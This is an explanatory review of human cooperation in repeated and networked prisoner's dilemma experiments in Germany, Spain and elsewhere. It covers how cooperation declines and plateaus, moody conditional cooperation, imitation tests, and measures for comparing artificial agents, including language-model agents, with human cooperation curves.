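# Do artificial agents reproduce the early decline and later plateau of human cooperation in repeated games?

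## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how cooperation curves are compared

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by acting selfishly (defecting), whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Economists, psychologists and biologists use it to study cooperation, usually over many rounds, in which players can respond to earlier moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in early 1950. Standard game theory predicted that both would defect in every round, but they did not, and people in later experiments mostly have not either.

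In larger groups, cooperation falls early and then levels off. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, compared three experiments in which people on a grid played against their neighbours for 25 to 52 rounds. In all three, 55 to 70 percent of players cooperated at the start, and the share then fell quickly to between 15 and 35 percent. Researchers have since built many kinds of artificial agent to imitate human players, from simple fixed rules to large language models. It is unclear which of these agents reproduce the early decline and later plateau, and whether the ones that do also make decisions as people do. The answer depends a good deal on which version of the game the agents play and how closely two curves must match to count as a good fit.

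### The game and its variants

Each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R, and if both defect, each receives the punishment P. When only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator is left with the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. One set of numbers that fits:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
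| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| You defect | 4 (T) | 1 (P) |

Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting therefore always earns one unit more, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed data from a German experiment with these payoffs, in units of ten euro cents, in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. For repeated games they add the condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 4), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating against a defector. Without this condition, two players could earn at least as much by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating steadily.

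In the weak version of the game, P and S are equal. Experimenters in Madrid and Zaragoza used T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0. Players still earn more by defecting against a cooperator, but against a defector they earn the same whether they cooperate or defect, so one would expect more cooperation than in the strict version. Comparing agents in a strict game with people in a weak one therefore mixes the difference between agents and people with the difference between the games.

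In a networked prisoner's dilemma, each player occupies one point of a network, often a square grid, and plays all of their neighbours at once. Each player makes a single choice per round, which applies to every neighbour. Jung and Hoey (2017), in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this the broadcast model. A player's payoff is the sum over all neighbours. If three of a player's four neighbours cooperate, cooperating earns 3 × 3 + 0 = 9 and defecting earns 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 under the strict payoffs above; under the weak payoffs the figures are 21 and 30. If all four defect, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 4 in the strict game, while both earn 0 in the weak game. A networked player also cannot punish one defector alone, because defecting hurts any cooperating neighbours too. Results from two-player games, where retaliation has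 an exact target, therefore may not carry over.

Experimenters can keep each player's partner or neighbours fixed throughout a game or shuffle them after every round. With shuffling, a player who rewards or punishes someone will probably not face that person in the next round. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, ran both conditions in Madrid with the same 169 volunteers. In the shuffled part, players still saw on their screens what their neighbours had done in the previous round, but most of those neighbours had since been replaced. Shuffling is a useful control because it removes only the lasting relationship and keeps the payoffs the same.

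### Known and unknown endings

Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds. No round follows round 100, so it is an ordinary one-off dilemma and both defect. In round 99, both know that defection will follow whatever they do now, so cooperation cannot earn a later reward and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, shows that constant defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by deviating at any point, including points that actual play never reaches. The argument also works if both players know only the maximum length of the game.

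The backward induction argument for defecting in every round needs very strong assumptions about what the players believe. Each must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, even after, say, fifty rounds in which the other has cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of known length behave much like people in games of unknown length until the last few rounds.

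When nobody knows which round is the last, the induction has nowhere to begin. The usual way to model this is a continuation probability δ: after every round, the game goes on with probability δ. Now consider a player facing an opponent who uses the strategy called Grim, which cooperates until the other side defects once and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout brings R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting at once brings T a single time and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

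δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold is 1/3 for the payoffs in the table and 0.3 for the weak payoffs. *Facing the Grim Truth* describes an experiment based on this calculation, in which people play against a robot they know uses Grim. The threshold for that experiment's payoffs is 0.5.

Above the threshold, two Grim players are in equilibrium with each other and cooperate for ever. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. The folk theorem implies that, if the future matters enough, some equilibrium exists for any chosen frequency of mutual cooperation. This makes it hard to predict a plateau from theory, because a group that settles at 20 percent and one that settles at 80 percent can both be consistent with it. Theory still explains some of the data. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled earlier experiments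 and found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium can support it. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games with random continuation to games of known length and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour.

Players in the network experiments in Madrid and Germany did not know how many rounds they would play. In Madrid, the organisers drew the number at random between 40 and 60. The unravelling of cooperation before a known last round is therefore a poor explanation for the early decline, which in Madrid was over after about 25 of the 47 rounds.

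### Rounds within a match, and one match after another

A match is one complete repeated game against the same partner or neighbours. Cooperation can change over the rounds within a match, and also over successive matches as players gain experience. Plots of these two changes often have the same shape, so they are easy to confuse.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette report that where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, it decreases with experience and converges to a low level. This is also a decline followed by something like a plateau, but it occurs as players gain experience across matches. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) distinguish how players begin a match from how cooperation breaks down during it, and treat the effect of experience as a further question.

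The Madrid experiment contains both kinds of change. In the first game, on a fixed grid, more than half the volunteers cooperated at the start, and cooperation then fell. The same people next played 60 rounds with shuffled neighbours, where cooperation hovered around 20 percent. When they began a second game on a new fixed grid, cooperation partly recovered, to 32 percent, then fell again, faster than in the first game. Grujić and colleagues attribute the difference between the two fixed-grid games to learning.

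An agent whose memory is erased before each game could reproduce the decline in cooperation within each game, but not the lower level of cooperation at the start of the second. An algorithm that needs thousands of rounds to reduce its cooperation may finish at a human level, but the volunteers in Madrid reached that level in 25 rounds.

### Timing, level and stability

An agent population can resemble people in when its cooperation falls, the level at which it settles, or how steady it stays afterwards, without resembling them in the other two.

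Timing covers whether cooperation declines early and how fast. One way to measure the speed is to fit a curve. For the German data, Grujić and colleagues used C(t) = C(1) · Γ^(t−1), where C(t) is the cooperation rate (the share of players who cooperate) in round t and Γ is the factor by which it shrinks each round. They estimated C(1) = 0.49 and Γ = 0.94 for groups with shuffled neighbours and found no significant difference for groups with fixed neighbours. At that pace, cooperation halves in about 11 rounds. Because the formula approaches zero, it can describe the speed of decline in a 25-round game but not a plateau above zero, so a curve for a longer game needs an added constant.

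The level of the plateau is the average cooperation rate once the decline is over, for instance from round 26 onwards. An average over the whole game differs because it includes the early rounds, when cooperation is high. Agents' cooperation can be close to the human level without following the same timing. In Jung and Hoey's simulations of agents guided by social sentiment, some populations stay fairly close to the human plateau but lack the initial drop that people go through to reach it.

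Stability concerns the cooperation rate after the early decline. The rate should not drift, and it should fluctuate about as much as it does among people. The size of these fluctuations depends heavily on the number of players. If 625 players each cooperate independently with probability 0.35, the rate varies across rounds by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 16 players, the standard deviation is about 12 points. A small simulation can therefore look unstable next to a large human experiment just because it has fewer players.

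### Measures of fit, and a flat line that scores well

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared language-model agents with people using several standard measures, three of which matter most for reading such comparisons. One is root mean squared error, which gives a typical size for the gap between two curves. To calculate it, one squares the gap in each round, averages the squares over all rounds and takes the square root. The result is in the same units as the cooperation rate, so 0.07 means a typical gap of 7 percentage points, though squaring gives large gaps extra weight.

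Correlation of levels ignores the size of the gap between the agents' cooperation rate and the human rate. It is close to 1 when the agents' rate is above its own average in the same rounds in which the human rate is above its own, and close to 0 when there is no such relation. Correlation of round-to-round changes measures whether cooperation among the agents goes up when it goes up among people. A low value is only weak evidence against an agent, because most of the changes on the plateau are noise and would not match between two groups of people either.

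A constructed example, with invented numbers, shows how these measures can mislead. Let the human cooperation rate be

0.35 + 0.25 · exp(−t/7),

where t runs from 0 in the first round to 51 in the last, 52 rounds in all. It starts at 0.60, has completed 95 percent of its fall after 21 rounds and then stays near 0.35. Three imaginary agent populations play the same game. The first cooperates at exactly 0.35 in every round. The second follows the human curve perfectly in shape but sits 10 points lower. In the third, cooperation falls in a straight line from 0.60 to zero and never levels off.

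| Constructed population | Average rate | Root mean squared error | Correlation of levels | Correlation of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human curve | 0.386 | – | – | – |
| Flat at 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.070 | undefined | undefined |
| Human shape, 10 points lower | 0.286 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Straight fall to zero | 0.300 | 0.161 | 0.77 | undefined |

The flat population has the lowest root mean squared error, and its average is within 4 percentage points of the human average, although its cooperation never declines. Its error is low because human cooperation declines only in about the first 20 rounds, and a constant 0.35 is nearly right for the rest of the game. A longer game would lower its error further. Raising the constant to 0.386 would match the human average exactly and cut the error to 0.06. The population with the right decline has only the second-lowest error, and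 its average is the furthest of the three from the human average. Average level and pointwise error are therefore not enough to show whether agents reproduce the human pattern.

Correlation does not count the flat line as a match, because it is undefined for a series that never varies. With a little random noise added to the line, it would be near zero. But correlation can also miss the lack of a plateau, since the straight fall scores 0.77 without one.

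Averaging over blocks of rounds also hides part of the decline. In the constructed human curve, cooperation averages 0.49 over the first ten rounds and 0.38 over the next ten, so a 25-point drop appears as a drop of about 11 points. Gao and Raffo (2026) plot ten-round averages in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* and warn that a single aggregate rate can obscure differences in dynamics. One of their models finished a 100-round game near the human rate after cooperating considerably more than humans for most of it.

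A problem similar to the flat-line one also occurs in real results. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced part of their language-model population with agents that choose at random, in steps of 10 percent. The mixture with 60 percent random agents had the lowest root mean squared error, 0.049, half that of the population with none (0.098). Random agents cooperate half the time in every round, so they contribute a constant 30 percentage points of cooperation to that mixture, regardless of what other players do. Its correlation of levels was 0.569, lower than the 0.612 without any random agents. For their main illustration, the researchers chose a mixture with 20 percent random agents. Its error (0.109) was more than twice that of the 60 percent mixture, but it followed the human curve better, with a correlation of 0.690 for levels and 0.469 for changes.

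## Network experiments with people in Germany and Spain

The clearest human data on the early decline and later plateau come from three experiments in which people played on square grids. Researchers call them Plön, Madrid and Zaragoza, after the places where the organisers worked. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. Players on one side of a grid were also neighbours of those on the opposite side, so everyone on a grid had the same number of neighbours.

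### Who played, and under what rules

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) reported the Plön experiment in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. The organisers worked at a Max Planck Institute in Plön, but the students took part in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn. The 400 first-semester biology students played in groups of 16 on 4×4 grids. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for all 25 rounds, while the other ten got new neighbours after every round.

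In Madrid, 169 students from an engineering campus played on one 13×13 grid, each with eight neighbours, including diagonal ones. In the Zaragoza experiment, 1,229 final-year pupils from 42 schools played at the same time over the web (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012, *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*). Of these, 625 played on a 25×25 grid with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on an irregular network, where most had only a few neighbours and some had as many as 16. Another team later rebuilt the Zaragoza game with language-model agents.

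In their 2014 comparison, Grujić and colleagues used only the players with fixed neighbours on the three grids:

| | Plön | Madrid | Zaragoza |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 240, in 15 groups | 169, in one group | 625, in one group |
| Grid | 4×4 | 13×13 | 25×25 |
| Neighbours per player | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rounds | 25 | 47 | 52 |
| Game | strict | weak | weak |
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 10, 7, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 0, 0 |
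| Names of the two choices | cooperative and non-cooperative | two colours | two colours |
| Participants | university students | university students | pupils aged 17 or 18 |

The original Zaragoza paper reports 51 rounds, not 52. Pupils had 20 seconds to choose, and if they ran out of time the computer chose for them, repeating their previous choice nine times out of ten. The computer made about a tenth of all choices, so anyone who tests artificial agents against these data is comparing them with players who are somewhat more consistent from round to round than the pupils were. The Madrid experiment had a similar rule with a 30-second limit, but there the computer made at most four of the 169 choices in more than 90 percent of rounds.

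### How fast cooperation fell, and how far

Overall, cooperation started at 55 to 70 percent and ended at 15 to 35 percent. Plön had the highest start (70.0 percent), the fastest decline and the lowest end. In Madrid, cooperation declined over about 25 rounds and ended close to the 20 percent level of the shuffled game there. In Zaragoza, it fell quickly from around 60 percent to around 40, then more slowly to around 30.

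The exponential curve that Grujić and colleagues fitted to the Plön data fits the middle of the game better than the start. It gives first-round cooperation in the shuffled groups as 49 percent, but the actual figure was 70.6 percent. Most of that gap must have closed in the first few rounds, so cooperation initially fell much faster than the fitted rate. Agents that followed the curve exactly would start about 20 percentage points too low.

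"Plateau" is only roughly accurate because of the slow second phase in Zaragoza. Some later papers omit this phase. For instance, *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity* describes a fall "to a relatively constant value of about 35%" on both networks.

Cooperation among agents tuned to the figures in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) would stop declining too early and finish about five points above the level Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues reported.

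It is also unclear whether cooperation in Plön reached a plateau. The experiment lasted 25 rounds, about as long as the decline alone took in Madrid, and Traulsen and colleagues state that their groups did not reach a stationary state. In the 2014 comparison, Grujić and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of all three experiments. Cooperation in Plön, though already low, could therefore still have been falling when the experiment ended.

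### Why the three curves differ

Differences in design may explain why the curves differ. Plön's instructions called one choice cooperative, which may have encouraged students to begin with it. Under Plön's strict payoffs, players earned less by cooperating among defectors than by defecting, which could explain why cooperation ended low. The experiments also differed in grid size, number of neighbours, players' age and length of play.

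All of these changed along with the place, so the comparison does not isolate culture. It also covers only two European countries, and the two Spanish experiments differ in ways that nationality cannot explain. Fifteen of the 169 students in Madrid defected in every round, but the Zaragoza grid had no comparable group, although both experiments used the same payoffs and neutral wording. Grujić and colleagues call the Madrid defectors puzzling and offer no firm explanation.

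The Madrid and Zaragoza experiments also had only one grid group each. Players react to their neighbours, who react to theirs, so the choices of 625 people on one grid are not independent. A second group in Zaragoza might have settled at a cooperation rate a few percentage points higher or lower.

### Three games in a row in Madrid

The Madrid students knew beforehand that they would play on a fixed grid, then with shuffled neighbours, then on a new fixed grid. Cooperation declined in the first game, stayed around 20 percent throughout the second and was back up to 32 percent at the start of the third, which lasted 58 rounds. The decline in the third game was shorter than in the first and ended at about the same level.

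Grujić and colleagues attribute the flat middle part in Madrid to the students' understanding that they could not build up cooperation with neighbours who changed every round. In Plön, however, shuffling alone did not have this effect. The shuffled groups there were newcomers, who began at 70.6 percent and declined just as the fixed groups did. The Madrid students had already been through one decline before the shuffling started, and so had the pupils in Zaragoza, whose shuffled game also began at a low level. Experience therefore probably explains much of the missing decline in these two shuffled games.

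Experience cannot explain why cooperation rose again in the third game, however. By then the students had played 107 rounds, yet they cooperated more than they had with shuffled neighbours. Fixed neighbours apparently gave some of them a reason to try again. We cannot tell how much each earlier game contributed to the third game's lower start, because no group in Madrid played two games with fixed neighbours in a row.

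The team also sorted the students into types. "Mostly" in the table means that a student made the same choice more than two-thirds of the time, however many neighbours had cooperated:

| Type of player | First fixed game | Shuffled game | Second fixed game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Responded to neighbours | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
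| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

The number who always or mostly defected rose from 41 to 74 when shuffling began, and was still 69 after fixed neighbours returned.

Within each fixed game, the students' behaviour changed less. The team compared the first 20 rounds with the last 20 and found no significant change in the second fixed game. In the first fixed game, students who had just defected became less likely to return to cooperating, while those who had just cooperated responded to their neighbours as before. This is evidence against most students having played a version of Grim, the strategy of permanent retaliation, because continued cooperation would then have become rarer too.

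### Moody conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperation means cooperating more often when more of the others cooperated in the previous round. In Madrid, Grujić and colleagues found this only among players who had themselves just cooperated. Those who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate whatever their neighbours had done, and slightly less likely when many neighbours had cooperated. The team called this moody conditional cooperation, treating a player's last choice as their mood.

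The 2014 comparison found the pattern in all three experiments. Straight lines fitted to the choices give the following chances of cooperating in the next round:

| | Just cooperated, no neighbour did | Just cooperated, all neighbours did | Just defected, no neighbour cooperated | Just defected, all neighbours cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plön | 20% | 55% | 22% | 14% |
| Madrid, responsive players only | 38% | 100% | 15% | 5% |
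| Zaragoza grid | 46% | 58% | 35% | 20% |

The Plön figures follow from the 2012 re-analysis by Grujić and colleagues, and the Madrid figures follow from parameters in a theoretical paper by Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*. The Madrid row looks more extreme partly because it excludes players who nearly always made the same choice. The downward slope after defection is the least certain part of the pattern. On Zaragoza's irregular network, the slope was small enough that it could be zero.

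To check that players responded to their neighbours, the researchers used a randomisation test. They kept each person's sequence of choices intact but moved people to random positions on the grid, so that everyone had new neighbours, and then recalculated the chances of cooperating. The link with neighbours' choices disappeared, whereas a coincidental link would have survived the move. In Plön a trace remained until the researchers left out the first two rounds, when high cooperation everywhere made players appear to respond even to neighbours they had never seen.

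This test supports the conditional part of the rule better than the moody part. Moving people around does not change the order of their own choices, so players still cooperate more often after cooperating than after defecting, whatever the cause. Stable differences between people can produce this gap without any moods. Suppose half the players cooperate at random in 20 percent of rounds and the other half in 60 percent. Overall, the chance of cooperating is then 50 percent after cooperation and 33 percent after defection, because those who have just cooperated are more often from the cooperative half. The gap in Zaragoza with no cooperating neighbours is smaller, at 11 points. Stable differences cannot easily explain why players responded to their neighbours after cooperating but did not respond, or responded in the opposite direction, after defecting.

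Applying the Zaragoza figures round by round to a population that starts at 60 percent cooperation, with everyone's neighbourhood taken as average, gives 42 percent in the second round, 38 percent in the third and about 37 percent from then on. An unchanging rule of this kind produces a quick drop, but not the slow fall to 30 percent that followed in the experiment. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues similarly suggest that some conditional cooperators gradually became defectors, since the share of pupils who rarely cooperated grew during the game. The Madrid team, however, found little sign of such a change within a game.

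The motive behind the pattern is uncertain too. In Madrid's shuffled game, the responsive players no longer cooperated more after seeing cooperation, which fits the idea that they had been rewarding particular neighbours. But the Plön students responded the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or shuffled, although shuffling prevented them from rewarding anyone for an earlier choice. They may have been reacting to how the last round had gone, or forming expectations about the whole group.

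### Differences between players, and what cooperation cost them

A group average of 30 percent could come from people who all cooperate in 30 percent of rounds, or from a few who always cooperate and many who never do. The results of the experiments fell between these extremes. In Zaragoza, the share of rounds in which a pupil cooperated ranged almost continuously from near zero to nearly 100 percent. A few pupils cooperated in more than 70 percent of rounds, a sizeable number in less than 20 percent, and most were in between. The range was narrower in Plön, where nobody cooperated in more than 65 percent of rounds and only five of the 240 students with fixed neighbours always defected. Dividing people into cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators is therefore a convenient simplification, and the number in each category depends on where one draws the line.

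People who cooperated more earned less in all three experiments. The 2014 comparison plotted each player's earnings, as a multiple of the average in their experiment, against the share of rounds in which the player cooperated. The slopes were −0.61 in Plön, −0.64 in Madrid and −0.50 in Zaragoza. Based on these slopes, a player who always cooperated would earn less than one who never did, by between half and two-thirds of average earnings.

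Some of this follows directly from the rules. With the same neighbours, a cooperator in the weak game earns 30 percent less than a defector. Cooperators could have made up the difference only if their neighbours had responded by cooperating much more than defectors' neighbours did, and this evidently did not happen. The slope is a better guide than the Madrid team's earlier comparison of player types, which concluded that the types earned similar amounts, apart from a slight advantage for defectors in the first game. That game had only three cooperators, and its large group of responsive players mixed people who cooperated often with people who seldom did. The slope takes these differences into account.

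### Did people copy the best earner?

Many theoretical models assume that players copy whichever neighbour earned the most. In simulations, this rule can keep cooperation high on a grid, because cooperators form clusters and earn more from one another than nearby defectors earn. The three experiments made it possible to check whether people follow this rule.

Between 63 and 76 percent of choices matched the previous choice of the best earner in the neighbourhood, but this is weak evidence that people were imitating the best earner. There were only two choices, and the best earner was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason looked like an imitator. In Plön, the rate of apparent imitation was almost identical to the rate of defection.

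The same randomisation test can show how much apparent imitation arises by chance, because people cannot have imitated neighbours they never saw. In Madrid, apparent imitation was about as common after the researchers moved players to random positions in the data as before. In a questionnaire afterwards, none of the Madrid students said they had copied the best earner. For Plön, the 2012 re-analysis found slightly more imitation than chance would produce, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001 with fixed neighbours). The tests therefore do not exclude some copying, but they make it unlikely that copying was the main rule people followed.

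People also made choices that they could not have copied from their neighbours. In Plön, defectors whose four neighbours had all defected switched to cooperation about 25 percent of the time, based on 1,400 such situations. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection 28 percent of the time, but this estimate is based on only 45 situations. Traulsen and colleagues treated these switches as random exploration and combined them with imitation in a model that matched the observed decline in cooperation well. They also found that players switched more often when a neighbour who had made the opposite choice had earned much more than they had.

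The 2014 comparison, which Traulsen, Semmann and Milinski joined after running the Plön experiment, interpreted this last finding differently. Payoff gaps depend on how many neighbours cooperated, so a player who responds only to neighbours' choices will also seem to respond to their earnings. When the researchers separated the Plön data by number of cooperating neighbours, the effect of the payoff gap disappeared. Two different rules could therefore account for the same group curve, and the researchers needed data on individual choices to distinguish them.

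Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, later tested the role of payoffs directly by having 144 people in Brussels play 50 rounds on 4×4 grids. Five groups saw what their neighbours had earned, and four saw only their neighbours' choices. Cooperation fell from 50 percent to around 30 percent within about ten rounds in both conditions, but players who could see earnings were more likely to switch when a neighbour with the opposite choice had earned much more. The statistical model treats 7,200 choices by 144 people as independent, which overstates the certainty of this result. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that people ignore their neighbours' earnings altogether. Grujić and Lenaerts add that players may have been reacting emotionally to inequality rather than deliberately copying success.

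### Fixed neighbours made little difference to the level

If cooperators protected one another by forming clusters, cooperation should be higher with fixed neighbours than with shuffled ones. The Plön experiment tests this most cleanly, because different students played in the two conditions. Cooperation differed significantly in only one of the 25 rounds, and that difference was no longer significant after Traulsen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

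The shape of the network also made little difference in Zaragoza. The cooperation curves for the grid and the irregular network were almost identical, although theory had predicted that an irregular network with a few highly connected players would be especially good for cooperation. Players with many neighbours did not cooperate at a clearly different rate from those with few, but there were too few highly connected players to be sure. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) also found no significant effect of network shape when groups of 24 played a related game, contributing to a shared pool, on five different networks.

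Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, object that most of these experiments used payoffs for which theory predicts no benefit from a fixed network. Suppose cooperating costs a player c per neighbour and gives each neighbour b. One model of imitation implies that cooperation should last only if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours. For other prisoner's dilemmas, the corresponding ratio is

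(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S).

This gives 3 for Plön, where players had four neighbours, and 5.67 for Madrid, where they had eight. Neither meets the condition.

Rand and colleagues arranged people in rings to test whether cooperation lasts when its benefit-to-cost ratio is greater than each player's number of neighbours. In a laboratory experiment with 109 Yale students, players had two neighbours and the ratio was 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when they were shuffled. The team then ran 15-round games online with 1,163 people, varying both the ratio and the number of neighbours. Where the ratio was greater than the number of neighbours, cooperation levelled off at a high rate after an initial adjustment. Otherwise it kept falling. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated also defected less often when the ratio was greater (5.1 percent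 of the time, against 14.1 percent), which helped clusters of cooperators survive.

The Zaragoza experiment is a problem for this account because its ratio was also 5.67 and players on the grid had only four neighbours, so cooperation should have lasted. Rand and colleagues reply that the experiment had just one group per network, and that school pupils may have experimented more than older players. The Brussels experiment makes both replies less convincing. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs with a ratio of 5 for four neighbours and expected 45 to 60 percent cooperation. They tested nine groups with an average age of 24, but cooperation still fell to around 30 percent, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. The condition may work better on rings than on grids, or the ratio may have to exceed the number of neighbours by a wider margin. Players had only two neighbours in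 two of the three online combinations that met the condition.

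## Human results from other countries, from pairs and from longer games

In the grid experiments in Germany and Spain, each player had several neighbours, and in Plön and Madrid players did not know which round would be the last. Other experiments changed these conditions. Whether cooperation declines depends somewhat on where people live, but more on whether they play in pairs or groups. In long games played in pairs, cooperation can rise instead of declining. When players know how long a game will last, cooperation tends to collapse near the end rather than decline gradually from the start.

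### Public goods games in 16 cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran identical public goods games with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni later analysed the results by cultural area in *Culture and cooperation* (2010). In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pool. Here, each member of a four-person group received 20 units per period. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 units for every unit they contributed. If all four contributed everything, each ended the period with 32 units, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. A player who kept everything while the other three contributed everything ended with 44.

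The incentives are close to those of a prisoner's dilemma, and Embrey and colleagues point out that a game of this type with two players and two possible contributions is one. But when players can contribute from 0 to 20 units, an average of 8 could come from four people who each gave 8, or from two who gave 16 and two who gave nothing, so it does not mean that 40 percent of players cooperated.

Each group stayed together for ten periods, then played ten more in which members could pay to reduce one another's income, which the researchers call punishment.

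| Cultural area | Cities | Average contribution out of 20, no punishment | With punishment | Trend without punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English-speaking | Boston, Nottingham, Melbourne | 7.3 | 15.9 | declined |
| Protestant Europe | Copenhagen, Bonn, Zurich, St Gallen | 10.1 | 16.4 | declined |
| Orthodox or ex-communist | Minsk, Dnipropetrovsk, Samara | 10.0 | 11.9 | declined |
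| Confucian | Seoul, Chengdu | 7.9 | 14.2 | declined |
| Southern Europe | Athens, Istanbul | 5.8 | 6.5 | declined in Istanbul, more stable in Athens |
| Arabic-speaking | Muscat, Riyadh | 8.9 | 8.5 | more stable in both |

Without punishment, contributions fell in 13 of the 16 cities, so the early decline is common well beyond Germany and Spain. But students in Muscat and Riyadh contributed about 45 percent of their money on average, with little downward trend. Artificial agents whose cooperation stays flat at 45 percent would match the Zaragoza pupils poorly but might match these students fairly well. The evidence for stable contributions is limited, because Athens, Muscat and Riyadh together supplied only 36 of the 280 groups.

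The averages in the table cover all ten periods, so they mix high early contributions with lower late ones. Contributions in Seoul and Chengdu averaged almost as much as in the two Arabic-speaking cities, but they changed differently over time. Ten periods are also too few to show a plateau.

Gächter and colleagues tested whether the decline itself differed between cultural areas. For each group, they calculated the rank correlation between the period number and the group's average contribution, which is −1 if contributions fall in every period. These correlations differed strongly between areas (p = 0.0001). However, they measure how consistently contributions fell, not how far. A steady fall from 10 units to 9 would score −1, and so would a steady fall from 15 to 2.

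The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in contributions each factor accounted for:

| Source of variation | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural area | 3.9% | 21.3% |
| Differences between groups in the same area | 29.3% | 35.4% |
| Differences between individuals in the same group | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Period | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Unexplained | 43.4% | 28.9% |

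Without punishment, a student's contribution depended far more on which group of four the student joined than on cultural area. Some of the variation attributed to individuals is an artefact, because this method would attribute 7.5 percent to them even if contributions were completely random. The corresponding figure for groups is only 2.4 percent. Groups may grow more different over time because conditional cooperators respond to one another, so high or low early contributions lead to more of the same. A test of artificial agents therefore needs many human groups for comparison, since one group may be unusual even for its own city.

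Culture mattered much more once players could punish. In some places, players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, and this antisocial punishment went along with lower contributions. In southern Europe and the Arabic-speaking cities, the option to punish did not significantly raise contributions. The grid experiments had no punishment, so the 3.9 percent figure is the better guide to how much culture might matter there. But it comes only from students, and other people in the same countries may behave differently.

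### What people expect of one another

Lower contributions in some societies could mean that people there are less willing to cooperate, or that they are just as willing but expect less from others. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, separated these explanations with students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. Participants decided how much to contribute, estimated the others' average contribution, and filled in a table with the amount they would give for every possible average. The table measures willingness independently of expectations.

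Contributions were lower in Morocco and Turkey than in Britain and the United States. Attitudes in the tables differed little, and most people in all four countries were conditional cooperators. The countries differed mainly in that British and American students expected other people to contribute more. This fits the World Values Survey, in which 5 percent of people in Britain and 6 percent in the United States thought that most people were trying to take advantage of them, compared with 14 percent in Turkey and 20 percent in Morocco. Bigoni and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern within Italy, where northerners and southerners had similar attitudes but northerners expected more cooperation.

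If this explanation is right, societies should differ more in where cooperation starts than in how it declines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone contributes 80 percent of what they expect from the others, and expects the others to repeat the previous period's average. A group that starts out expecting 12 units contributes 9.6, then 7.7, then 6.1, while one that starts out expecting 8 contributes 6.4, then 5.1, then 4.1. In both groups, contributions fall by a fifth each period.

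Stable contributions in Athens, Muscat and Riyadh are hard to reconcile with this simple account. For contributions to stay level, players there would have to contribute almost as much as they expected others to, or keep expecting others to contribute more than they just had. Weber and colleagues did not test students in those three cities, so nobody can tell from their data whether attitudes there are unusual.

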